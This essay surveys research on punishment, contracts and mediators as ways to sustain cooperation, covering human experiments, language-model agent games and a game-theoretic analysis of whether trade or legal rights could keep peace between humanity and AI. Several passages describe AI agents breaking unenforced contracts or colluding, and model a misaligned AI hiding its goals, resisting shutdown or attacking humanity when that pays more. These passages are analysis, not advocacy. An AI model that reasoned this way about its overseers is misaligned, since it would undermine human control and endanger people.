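Traulsen and colleagues tested this with 100 people. When players could choose between taxes and individual fines, and non-payers of the tax were fined too, most of the group paid the tax in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and individual punishment almost disappeared. In groups that had only the tax, fining non-payers raised cooperation but cut average gains by about a third, to €0.51, only 11 cents more than a player could get by staying out. The researchers made the police expensive to test whether people preferred stability to efficiency, so cheaper enforcement might waste much less.

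Pool punishment is harder to start than to maintain. In *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015) note that it rarely emerges in very large populations, even if people can opt out of the game. In their model, a fund that rewards cooperators can start it, and the fund disappears once enough people are paying for punishment.

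### Punishing people who don't punish

Individuals can also punish second-order free-riders. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used a strategy for this called the moralist, which Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*. Moralists cooperate and punish anyone who defects or fails to punish. Because this includes anyone who fails to punish a non-punisher, the strategy doesn't need an endless series of further rules.

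Punishment could enforce a bad rule just as well as a good one. Boyd and Richerson acknowledged this in the title of their 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

Excluding free-riders is cheaper than fining them. If the four contributors in the example shut out the free-rider, they split the pot four ways and each get €1.55 instead of €1.24. A contributor therefore gains immediately if excluding someone costs less than €0.31. Sasaki and Uchida find that exclusion can overcome both difficulties they describe, even if it is costly and sometimes fails. Exclusion would also be practical with many AI agents, since an online service can block an account that sends too many requests.

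### When free-riders strike back

Free-riders can also fine cooperators. In experiments by Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter, some people punished high contributors, and how often they did so varied between societies. One likely motive is revenge by free-riders who had been fined.

With the payments above, retaliation raises the cost of punishing from €0.50 to €1.50. The free-rider then has to cooperate for five rounds, instead of two, before the punisher recovers the money. Traulsen and colleagues' players could punish a type of behaviour but not a particular person, so their results don't show how well either system would work if punished players could retaliate.

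Early evolutionary models assumed this possibility away. The standard model had four strategies, and it let only contributors punish and only free-riders be punished. García and Traulsen compare it with a version with 24 strategies, in which anyone can punish anyone, including loners, who stay out of the game. Cooperation collapses in that version. If loners can neither punish nor be punished, nine strategies remain and cooperation survives. A likely reason is that people can escape a population of free-riders by staying out only if the free-riders can't punish them for it.

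Coordinating punishment doesn't necessarily help cooperation. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (2019), García and Traulsen found that organised punishment can emerge from individual interactions, but that free-riders can also organise against contributors.

AI agents that follow a fixed rule could punish defectors regardless of the cost. In the game above, one agent per group that always fined free-riders would make contributing worthwhile for everyone else. Its owner would pay €0.50 for each free-rider fined, and nothing once everyone contributed. But the agent would have to fine the right people, which language models don't always do.

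### Early experiments with language models

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a donation game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. After each generation, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. In one version, donors could also spend any amount to destroy twice as much of the recipient's wealth.

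The option to punish raised average wealth among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, sharply lowered it among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, and made little difference to GPT-4o agents. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.7% and Claude agents in 0.06%. Punishment may have helped Claude agents mainly as a threat, but their results varied so much across five runs that the improvement could be due to chance. Agents could also benefit from punishing even if it did nothing for cooperation, because only the richer half survived and making others poorer could improve an agent's own chances.

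In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents, all copies of the same model, played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pot, which grew by a factor of 1.6. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to give another agent one token or to take away three. The table compares people in an earlier experiment with the models that had five runs each.

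| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 18.3 | 93% by the end | near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
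| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The three reasoning models, in the last rows, contributed less than the others, but only o1-mini free-rode most of the time. The o3-mini agents mostly contributed a fixed, middling amount.

The table provides little evidence that sanctions caused the cooperation. GPT-4o almost always chose the group with sanctions and contributed well, yet it never punished anyone. At medium effort, o3-mini always chose the group with sanctions but contributed only about half of its tokens. Llama and GPT-4o may simply have been inclined to contribute and to join the group that sounded more cooperative.

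All the models preferred rewards to punishments, while people did the opposite. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, so it wastes nothing, but it is a weak incentive. In a group of seven, an agent that keeps all 20 tokens ends up with 15.4 more than if it had contributed them. If the other six each spent one token on punishing it, it would lose 18 tokens, more than it gained by free-riding. To achieve the same with rewards, they would have to give a contributor at least 16 tokens in total.

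These models are now old, and the gap between reasoning models and others may have closed. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), recent models defected as often in one-shot dilemmas when they reasoned first as when they didn't, though the benchmark didn't include fines.

### Fines that hit the wrong agents

The 2026 results in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) are less encouraging. Teo had groups of four agents play ten rounds with 20 tokens each. Every token in the pot returned 0.4 to each player, and an agent could pay one token to take three from another. In a human experiment with the same rules, punishment raised contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. Among the agents, it lowered them at every model size:

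| Size of Qwen 2.5 model (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| **1.5** | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| **3** | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| **7** | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| **14** | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| **32** | 8.0 | 7.5 |

Three of the six models punished high contributors more than low ones. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each extra token an agent contributed was associated with 0.62 more punishment. A contributor already loses 0.6 of every token contributed, so punishment at this rate at least doubles the cost of contributing. Only the largest model clearly aimed its punishment at low contributors.

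The misdirected fines don't look like revenge. How much an agent punished others in one round had almost no relation to how much it had been punished in the round before, and two of the models targeted high contributors in the first round, when they had nothing to avenge. But the agents never learned who had punished them, so they couldn't have retaliated against anyone in particular.

Even well-aimed fines might have had little effect on these agents, because an agent that doesn't adjust to what happens can't learn much from a fine. Human contributions fall over the rounds when there is no punishment, but the agents' contributions stayed level or rose, and Teo concludes that they didn't revise their expectations as they played. Qwen 2.5 is an old family of fairly small models, so the result doesn't show how current systems behave, but it is a reason not to assume that sanctions will work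 on AI agents as they do on people.

Agents punish correctly when told whom to punish. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues had eight Llama 3 agents share restaurant bills and assigned them strategies, including punishing ones such as the moralist's. The only defectors were "reluctant cooperators", who ordered expensive meals until somebody punished them. When the model judged how much punishment cost, the defectors took over. When the researchers set the fine at three or six times what the punisher paid, moralists and other punishers displaced the defectors. The researchers ran only six simulations of ten rounds each, and no agent had to work out for itself that punishing was worthwhile.

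Other recent designs change who can punish and who pays for it:

- In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026), three cooperators and three free-riders play for 20 rounds, and agents on either side can punish. Taking one unit from another agent costs 0.3. Withholding a unit from the pot gains a free-rider 0.75, so a cooperator can cancel that gain for 0.225, but free-riders can retaliate just as cheaply.
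- *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adds managers, elections and a setting for how openly the group sees punishments.
- In *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026), a defector automatically loses a fixed amount for each cooperating neighbour, at no cost to anyone else. This removes the second-order problem by assumption. The assumption may suit a platform whose software collects the fines, although somebody still has to pay for the software.

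### Threatening an AI that expects to be shut down

Punishment deters only a player who has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal penalties couldn't deter a misaligned AI under today's law, because its owner already wants to delete or retrain it. They cite the economist George Stigler's point that capital punishment leaves no room for a heavier penalty. If the law already executes robbers, for instance, a robber faces no extra penalty for killing witnesses.

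The argument is correct for the state of nature, where humanity attacks no matter what the AI does and a peaceful AI ends up with nothing. A penalty for attacking would not change this, because people would shut the AI down anyway if it lost, and nobody would be left to punish it if it won.

But the argument fails if an AI can lower its risk of shutdown by behaving well. Saklakov's patient AI gets a reward of 1 per step and has a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. Suppose people may shut it down at any step even if it behaves, but certainly do so if they catch it breaking a rule. If caught, it loses all the future reward it could have expected from behaving. In the last column of the table, breaking the rule is assumed to be worth 20 to the AI, which it keeps even if caught.

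| Risk of shutdown per step if the AI behaves | Loss if caught | Chance of being caught needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 2.0 | Even certainty isn't enough |
| **10%** | 9.2 | Even certainty isn't enough |
| **1%** | 50.3 | 40% |
| **0.1%** | 91.0 | 22% |

The penalty is the same in every row, but its effect is about ten times as strong when a well-behaved AI has a 0.1% risk of being shut down as when the risk is 10%. People can therefore make the threat of shutdown more effective by shutting down well-behaved AIs less often.

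Salib and Goldstein expect a company to replace an AI once it finds that the AI's goals differ from its own. Until then, bad behaviour may reveal the difference, so even a misaligned AI has a reason to behave well. But the threat of replacement deters only behaviour that people can detect, and it gives the AI a reason to hide its goals. It also does little to deter an attack that the AI is almost sure to win.

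Salib and Goldstein also assume that nothing is worse for an AI than shutdown. People could threaten to work against an AI's goals after deleting it, but the threat would give the AI another reason to strike first.

Milder penalties work only if an AI has something to lose. People could reduce an AI's computing power or its access to tools, provided that it would otherwise have kept them. A fine wouldn't affect an AI that can't own money. Salib and Goldstein would rather offer AIs legal rights, which they describe as a carrot instead of a stick, but they also regard basic rights as a precondition for imposing legal duties on AIs. If an AI could own property, a court could take that property as a penalty.

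## Agreements, contracts and mediators

Players can also agree before a game on what a defector will owe. Unlike a promise, such an agreement changes the payoffs, provided that somebody enforces it. The money goes to the injured player, who gains by collecting it, unlike a player who imposes a costly fine.

### How a payment changes the game

Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 sign a contract under which a player who defects pays the other t. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

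| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| **Row defects** | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, the row player earns 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. Against a defector, the row player earns t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases if the payment t is larger than 1, which makes it the dominant strategy. With a payment of 1.5, each player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1.5 if only one defects and 1 if both defect.

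The two comparisons don't always give the same threshold. In the game that Anwar and Georgalos's participants played against GPT-5.2, with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, a payment above 7 is enough to stop a player from defecting on a cooperator, but cooperating with a defector is better than defecting only if the payment is above 17. A contract with a payment of 10 would turn that game into a stag hunt, in which players still have to trust each other.

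Selfish players have a reason to sign a contract. In the first game, they would both defect without one and get 1 each. With a contract that sets a large enough payment, they both cooperate and get 2 each. The contract takes effect only if both sign, so neither can gain by refusing and hoping that the other stays bound.

### How commitment spreads

In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013) studied whether agreements of this kind could spread through a population by copying. They used the donation game, which, with a benefit b of 2 and a cost c of 1, is the prisoner's dilemma above with one point subtracted from every payoff.

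Some players in the model are proposers, who offer a deal before each game and pay m to arrange it. Anyone who accepts the deal and then defects owes the proposer damages of d. If the other player refuses, the proposer won't play, and both get nothing. When two proposers meet, only one pays m, so each pays m/2 on average.

Two strategies exploit the arrangement. Fake committers accept the deal and then defect. Commitment free-riders cooperate when someone else arranges a deal and defect otherwise, so they never pay for one. The table shows the payoffs when m is 0.5 and d is 1.5.

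| Strategy | Its payoff against a proposer | The proposer's payoff | Its payoff against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer** | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Defector** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Fake committer** | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Commitment free-rider** | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Proposers earn more than defectors, fake committers or free-riders, when they and that rival are equally common, if

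m < 2(b − c)/3 and d > c + 3m/4

Free-riders do no better than proposers if the cost of arranging the deal, m, is low enough, and fake committers do no better than proposers if the damages, d, are high enough. In the example, m must be below 0.67 and d must be above 1.375. Once the damages are high enough, raising them further has almost no effect. If arranging the deal costs too much, free-riders spread first, then defectors.

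Proposers do better if they also insist on splitting the cost. The conditions then become m < 2(b − c) and d > c + m/4. In the example, the first condition holds for any cost below 2, which is the pair's total gain from cooperating.

Han, Pereira and colleagues compared agreements with costly punishment. Punishment required a penalty of about 14 to produce as much cooperation when it cost the punisher only 0.05. It worked better than agreements when the costs were high, because punishers also penalized the free-riders. But an agreement exposes only those who accepted it to a penalty, so free-riders can't use it to take revenge on cooperators.

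### Free-riders who help

Free-riders earn more than proposers when nearly everyone is a proposer, and less when nearly everyone is a free-rider. The two should therefore coexist, as Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017) found in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*. In the example above, their formula gives a population of two thirds proposers and one third free-riders. Players defect only when two free-riders meet, which happens in one in nine encounters.

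The result changes if proposers have to pay before they know whether the other player will accept, as when someone pays a lawyer to draft a contract that the other side may never sign. A proposer then loses 0.5 each time it meets a defector. Defectors took over the population when there were no free-riders, but cooperation survived when free-riders were included, though proposers would make up only half of the population in the example.

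Free-riders help here because they are indistinguishable from defectors until somebody proposes a deal, so they can spread among defectors by chance without lowering their payoff. Once more than half of the population would accept a deal, proposing one becomes profitable.

In repeated games, free-riders generally made things worse. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* points out that one agreement can cover many rounds of a repeated game, so the cost of arranging it matters less. The most successful players proposed a deal, kept to it, and defected for the rest of the game if the other player broke it. Like grim trigger without a contract, this strategy does badly when players defect by accident. Letting players pay for an apology helps, but Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found that if the apology costs less than about c, players who defect and then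 apologise take over.

Proposers can also save money by arranging deals selectively. In *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas*, players first try to work out what their partner intends and propose a deal only if they are still unsure.

Loss of reputation can replace compensation as the penalty for breaking an agreement. In the simulations of *Words are not Wind* (2023), players commit publicly and lose standing if they break a commitment. Cooperation evolved in almost all cases where its benefit exceeded the combined cost of cooperating and arranging the agreement. But it declined when the benefit was very large compared with the arrangement cost, probably because players who entered agreements only to trick their partners could then spread. Lowering the arrangement cost therefore does not always help cooperation when loss of reputation is the only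 penalty.

An agreement can also assign the parties different roles. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) models two firms that do best by adopting different technologies, one of which is more profitable. A third party arranges the deal for a fee, and the firm with the more profitable technology compensates the other.

### Contracts between learning agents

The evolutionary models fix the terms of the deal in advance, but in *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) the agents chose the terms themselves. The agents learned by trial and error to maximise their own reward. Before each game, one agent could propose a contract that moved reward between the agents depending on what they did. The contract applied only if every agent accepted it.

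One of their games is a version of the apples and pollution dilemma, in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. An agent would refuse to sign a contract that only obliged it to clean, because it would get nothing in return. An agent that wants to eat apples can instead offer to pay another agent for each piece of waste removed. In another game, cars block an ambulance that loses 100 points for every moment of delay, while each car loses only 1. The ambulance can pay the cars to let it through.

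Christoffersen and colleagues prove that selfish agents will reach the highest possible total reward if the payments in their contracts can depend on everything the agents do and can be large enough. This holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning every equilibrium that doesn't depend on a threat a player would be unwilling to carry out.

The proof also shows that the proposer can keep all the gains, because the other agents accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than they would be without one. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each player gets 1 without a contract, and the two get 4 in total by cooperating. The proposer can demand a signing fee of 1, which leaves it with 3 and the other player with 1. Capping the payments would make the split fairer but could lower the total. If two or more agents can make proposals, the highest total is no longer guaranteed.

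In experiments with two, four and eight agents, contracts produced full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents that could only give each other gifts, or that had no way to transfer reward, ended up near mutual defection. In more complicated games, agents often failed to learn which contracts were worth proposing. Christoffersen and colleagues fixed this by first training the agents under randomly chosen contracts. With this method, contracts did at least as well as a single program controlling all the agents, except in a harvesting game where two agents had so much space that they hardly got in each other's way. In the public goods game, ordinary training with contracts worked better than this method.

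These agents had an easier task than real negotiators. The researchers designed the contracts by hand and left only the size of the payment open. The software also adjusted the rewards automatically, so no agent could break a contract.

Language-model agents can write the terms of their own agreements. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model cross a board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player held red chips and the other blue, so they often needed each other's help. Each got 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip left over. They could agree to pay for each other's later moves, but either could break the agreement.

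Wyse and colleagues tried three kinds of binding contract:

- A program transfers the agreed chips automatically, and a player who can't supply them scores zero.
- A separate language model rereads the negotiation before each move and decides whether the agreement covers it.
- Players agree to hand over some of their points if they reach the goal.

Contracts could improve on ordinary trading. The agents traded poorly when one player could reach the goal alone and the other couldn't. The independent player gains little from swapping chips, but the dependent player can offer up to 20 points from a possible score of 70. As in the ambulance game, a side payment gives the stronger player a reason to help.

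### Delegating to a mediator

Players who can't transfer money may still be able to use a mediator, a third party that follows a public rule to choose moves for any player who asks it to. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate and to defect for a player who delegates alone.

Delegating is never worse than defecting. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, because the mediator defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player acts independently, the mediator defects, so delegating gives the same result as defecting.

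*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) emphasises that a player can't pretend to delegate to a mediator and then make a different move. It also cites a proof by Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz that in any symmetric game, a mediator can make the outcome with the highest total payoff an equilibrium in which everyone delegates.

However, the mediator must stop contributing as soon as anyone stays out. Suppose three players each have one unit, and the public goods game multiplies contributions by 1.5. If the mediator contributes whenever at least two players delegate, the third can keep their unit and end up with 2 instead of 1.5. The stricter rule prevents this, but it also means one careless player can end cooperation for the whole group.

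### Comparing the remedies

Tewolde and colleagues designed CoopEval to compare contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation. They used four dilemmas:

- the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0
- the three-player public goods game just described
- a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the proceeds
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. Both get the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Each wants to go just below the other, so selfish players end up at 2.

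The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points and matched every model with every other. In the repeated games, each round had a 0.8 probability of being followed by another, and players saw the last three rounds. In the games with contracts or mediators, each player proposed a contract or mediator, the players voted, and the winning proposal became available.

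In the table, 0% is what players earn on average if everyone defects, and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average | Average after higher earners spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No support** | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| **Repetition with the same partner** | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| **Reputation, first-order** | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
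| **Reputation, higher-order** | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| **Mediator** | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Without support, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

Contracts had the highest average, mainly because of the public goods game. They barely beat mediators in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition did best in the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues also tested a stag hunt, which almost reversed the order. Players averaged 4.96 points out of 5 with first-order reputation and 4.33 with contracts, which seem to have confused the weaker models. Contracts are most useful when players are tempted to defect, and add needless complexity in a game like the stag hunt, where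 players only need reassurance that others will cooperate.

### Why contracts and mediators did better

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four remedies can support full cooperation in these dilemmas, at least if the players know enough about each other's past and expect to play for long enough. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under each remedy. The differences in the table therefore come from how easily the models found and followed the cooperative solution.

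Only one player needs to propose a contract with good terms, because once everyone has signed it, an agent that simply maximises its points will cooperate. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and all players then signed the winning contract even more often.

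Mediators require a little more from each player. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator even when it was in their interest, and under a strict rule this hurts everyone else. GPT-4o sometimes identified the best action but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable".

In repeated games, players must predict a partner's next move from a few past ones. This is harder when partners change, and the models did it badly. With reputation, they cooperated less with players who had just cooperated than with players who had no record. They defected against known defectors 80% to 100% of the time. Players therefore gained little from a good record and had little reason to build one.

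Some of the models' behaviour contradicts the theory. In the prisoner's dilemma with first-order reputation, the average score fell from 54% to 41% to 32% as the continuation probability rose from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9, even though a longer future should make cooperation more attractive. Higher-order information, which selfish players need to punish defectors without damaging their own standing, did not help either, perhaps because the models struggled with the long, nested histories that contained it.

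### When better-earning models spread

The last column of the table shows what would happen if users gradually switched to models that earned more. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and applied a version of the replicator equation 1,000 times. They couldn't do this for reputation, where the partners kept changing.

Without repetition, mediators or contracts, copying lowered scores because the other models exploited GPT-4o until it disappeared. When any of these was added, copying raised scores to nearly 100%. The models that cooperated with each other then earned the most, and those that failed to sign contracts, delegate to mediators or reciprocate lost users. The opposite happened in Willis and colleagues' large groups, where selfish agents spread because nothing made cooperation profitable.

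No model changed its behaviour, so the final scores don't mean that all six learned to cooperate. The average reaches 100% as soon as the models that take over cooperate with each other. Each pairing ran only three times, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single score.

Before copying began, some models gained a lot from contracts and others lost a lot. The non-reasoning version of Gemini scored 114% on average, more than it would have earned under full cooperation, because it collected payments from others. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice.

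The comparison also favours contracts and mediators because in CoopEval they work perfectly and cost nothing, while repetition has no outside enforcer. This difference explains part of the gap between 80% and 59%.

### When the agents must keep the contract themselves

Language-model agents behave very differently without that enforcer. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), a supplier and a customer negotiated a catering contract and then carried it out over several weeks. Prices changed, food spoiled and some deliveries went missing. Nothing forced either side to keep the agreement.

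The agents broke unenforced contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes, and kept doing so when the contracts became easier to fulfil. Telling them not to, or giving them an institutional incentive to comply, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but also reduced their earnings considerably.

An unreliable enforcer can still make cooperation dominant if the payments are larger. If a defector in the prisoner's dilemma has to pay t with probability p, cooperation is dominant when pt is above 1, so a payment that the enforcer collects half the time must be more than 2. The same adjustment applies to the damages in Han, Pereira and colleagues' model.

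But a defector can't pay more than it has. If it owns nothing except the 3 points from exploiting its partner, the enforcer must succeed more than a third of the time to deter it. Most AI agents own nothing, so someone would have to collect from the company or user behind them.

### Who checks what happened

An enforcer also has to identify who defected. If it judges each player correctly with probability a, switching from cooperation to defection raises a player's expected payment by t(2a − 1). To deter defection, the payment t must be above 1.25 if the enforcer is right 90% of the time and above 2 if it is right 75% of the time. No payment is large enough to deter defection if the enforcer is right only half the time.

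Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem assumes that the contract can depend on every agent's actions. They show that seeing only the results is enough if the results reveal who deviated. A dirty river may not reveal which member of a group failed to clean it. Wyse and colleagues report that the judge in their game was highly accurate, but it only had to decide whether an agreement covered a particular square. Deciding whether a supplier had made a reasonable effort would be much harder.

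### Badly written contracts

A contract does not prevent defection if the payment is too small. If the players in the first example agree on a payment of 0.5 instead of 1.5, each still earns half a point more by defecting, so both defect and end up with 1.

Contracts can also leave out what should happen when something goes wrong. If a contract promises a fixed number of meals and half the ingredients spoil, the supplier may be unable to comply, and the customer may treat bad luck as a breach. The agents that Sajja and colleagues tested wrote good contracts when there was little uncertainty. In one very unpredictable setting, only three of nine pairs of models agreed on terms that benefited both sides, and a simple negotiating program did better. The agents rarely included fallback clauses unless told to.

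A well-written contract can harm people who haven't signed it. Tewolde and colleagues explain the traveler's dilemma with a story about two sellers who keep undercutting each other. An agreement that solves the sellers' dilemma keeps prices high, so their customers pay more. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents could use the same tools to collude.

### When one side can overpower the enforcer

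Every contract and mediator here depends on a third party that the players can't defeat. If a player can escape payment nine times out of ten, a contract in the prisoner's dilemma must set the payment above 10 to deter defection, although the two players can earn only 4 between them. Raising the penalty doesn't help if the defector can keep everything anyway, and this is the central difficulty for any contract between humanity and an AI able to fight humanity.

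Programs that read each other's code can cooperate without an enforcer, but only if each side can be sure the other will run the code it has shown. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) discusses another possibility, in which players take turns giving up some of their options. Each checks that the other has done so before taking the next step, as states do when they dismantle nuclear warheads.

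The steps must be arranged so that neither side ever gains by stopping. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who gives up defection all at once gets 0 when the other defects. AI agents might be able to move in smaller steps, by adding lines of code that rule out particular ways of randomising between actions. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that cooperation is always achievable if players can give up randomised strategies in this way. If they can't, a safe sequence of steps may not exist, and finding out whether one exists can be computationally intractable.

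## Could trade under contract keep peace between humanity and AI?

Salib and Goldstein argue that contracts could prevent a war between humanity and AI by making peace too profitable for either side to give up, though they accept that a court can't enforce a contract against a player that can destroy the court. They propose giving capable AIs three rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, to own property, and to sue anyone who harms them. The aim is to protect people, so the argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious or can suffer.

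### A ban on deleting AIs

Many advocates of AI rights want more basic protections, such as a ban on deleting AIs or changing their goals without good reason. Owners could still make an AI work around the clock. Humanity's hostile action is therefore to exploit the AI instead of destroying it, and the AI either obeys or attacks. Humanity's payoff is listed first.

| | **AI attacks** | **AI obeys** |
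|---|---|---|
| **Humanity exploits** | 1000, 1000 | 3500, 1500 |
| **Humanity ignores** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Only the top right cell differs from the state of nature. There, humanity got 5,000 by attacking a peaceful AI, and the AI got nothing. The ban in effect transfers 1,500 of that to the AI. Exploiting is still humanity's dominant action, but an AI that people exploit now gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. This outcome is the game's only equilibrium, and both sides do better in it than in a war. But leaving the AI alone would be dangerous for people, because it would then get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by staying peaceful.

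The transfer must be above 1,000, or the AI would rather fight. It must also be below 2,000, or humanity would rather leave the AI alone, which invites an attack. If attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the upper limit falls to 999, and no transfer meets both conditions. Salib and Goldstein conclude that a slight change in the assumptions can make such rights useless.

The change is less abrupt than it looks, because the analysis covers only equilibria in which each side is certain to take one action. When no such equilibrium exists, there is still one in which both sides randomise. With a transfer of 1,001, the AI attacks only 0.2% of the time. If attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3,500, the AI attacks 33% of the time with the same transfer. The protection weakens gradually, although even a small chance of war may be unacceptable.

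Their other objection is stronger. Whatever the ban gives the AI, it takes from people, so people have a reason to repeal it later. An AI that expects this will attack first. People also have a reason to strike early if they expect the AI to become more powerful. Historians call this a Thucydides trap, after the Greek writer who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

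### Contracts that a court can enforce

A contract between humanity and an AI not to attack each other would be useless. If an attack killed all the judges, no court would be left to enforce it, as Salib points out in the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025).

Ordinary commercial contracts don't have this problem. People might give an AI time on a computing cluster to use for its own goals, in return for a cure for one kind of cancer. If either side fails to deliver, the courts still exist to enforce the contract. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 3 if both perform the contract. If one breaks it, damages and legal costs leave each side with 2. Without a court, a cheat would get 5 and the victim nothing, so neither side would make a deal.

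Contract rights are worth little to an AI by themselves. Without property rights, an AI's owner could take everything it earned. Without the right to sue, anyone could threaten to destroy the AI unless it accepted bad terms. Salib and Goldstein compare this to Portugal under the Inquisition, which confiscated the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business even with other Portuguese traders, because the Inquisition might imprison their debtors.

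The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that reputation might be enough. Most customers never sue a company that cheats them, but they can warn others. Salib replies that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and that it partly relies on law. Under current law, a company that emptied its AI's digital wallet would be taking its own money.

Filan suggests that informal arrangements work about 80% of the time, which is too unreliable for large projects. If a project needs 20 suppliers and each has an 80% chance of delivering, the chance that all 20 deliver is only about 1%. If each has a 99% chance, it rises to 82%. Reputation could therefore support some trade between people and AIs, but probably much less than enforceable contracts would.

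### The 1,667th trade

One trade is worth only 3 to each side, while a surprise attack is worth 5,000. But players can trade again and again, and an attack ends the game. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side decides in every round whether to trade or attack. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. The full game then looks like this:

| | **AI attacks** | **AI trades** |
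|---|---|---|
| **Humanity attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humanity trades** | 0, 5000 | more than 5000 each |

Unlike a ban on deletion, trade succeeds here because both sides gain from it, so neither has a reason to abolish the other's rights.

There is some evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Salib and Goldstein cite a review which found that studies linking trade to peace outnumbered those finding the opposite by about two to one. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. But human trading partners can usually expect to need each other in the future, and few could hope to eliminate the other side.

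### When future trade is worth less

The calculation gives a trade in the distant future the same weight as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would, in general, simply mean that more rounds were needed. This is true only up to a point. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, trading forever is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1−δ)

All future trade together is worth at least 5,000 only if δ is 0.9994 or higher. At 0.9995, trade takes 3,583 rounds to overtake an attack, instead of 1,667. At 0.999, all future trade is worth 3,000, so it never overtakes an attack.

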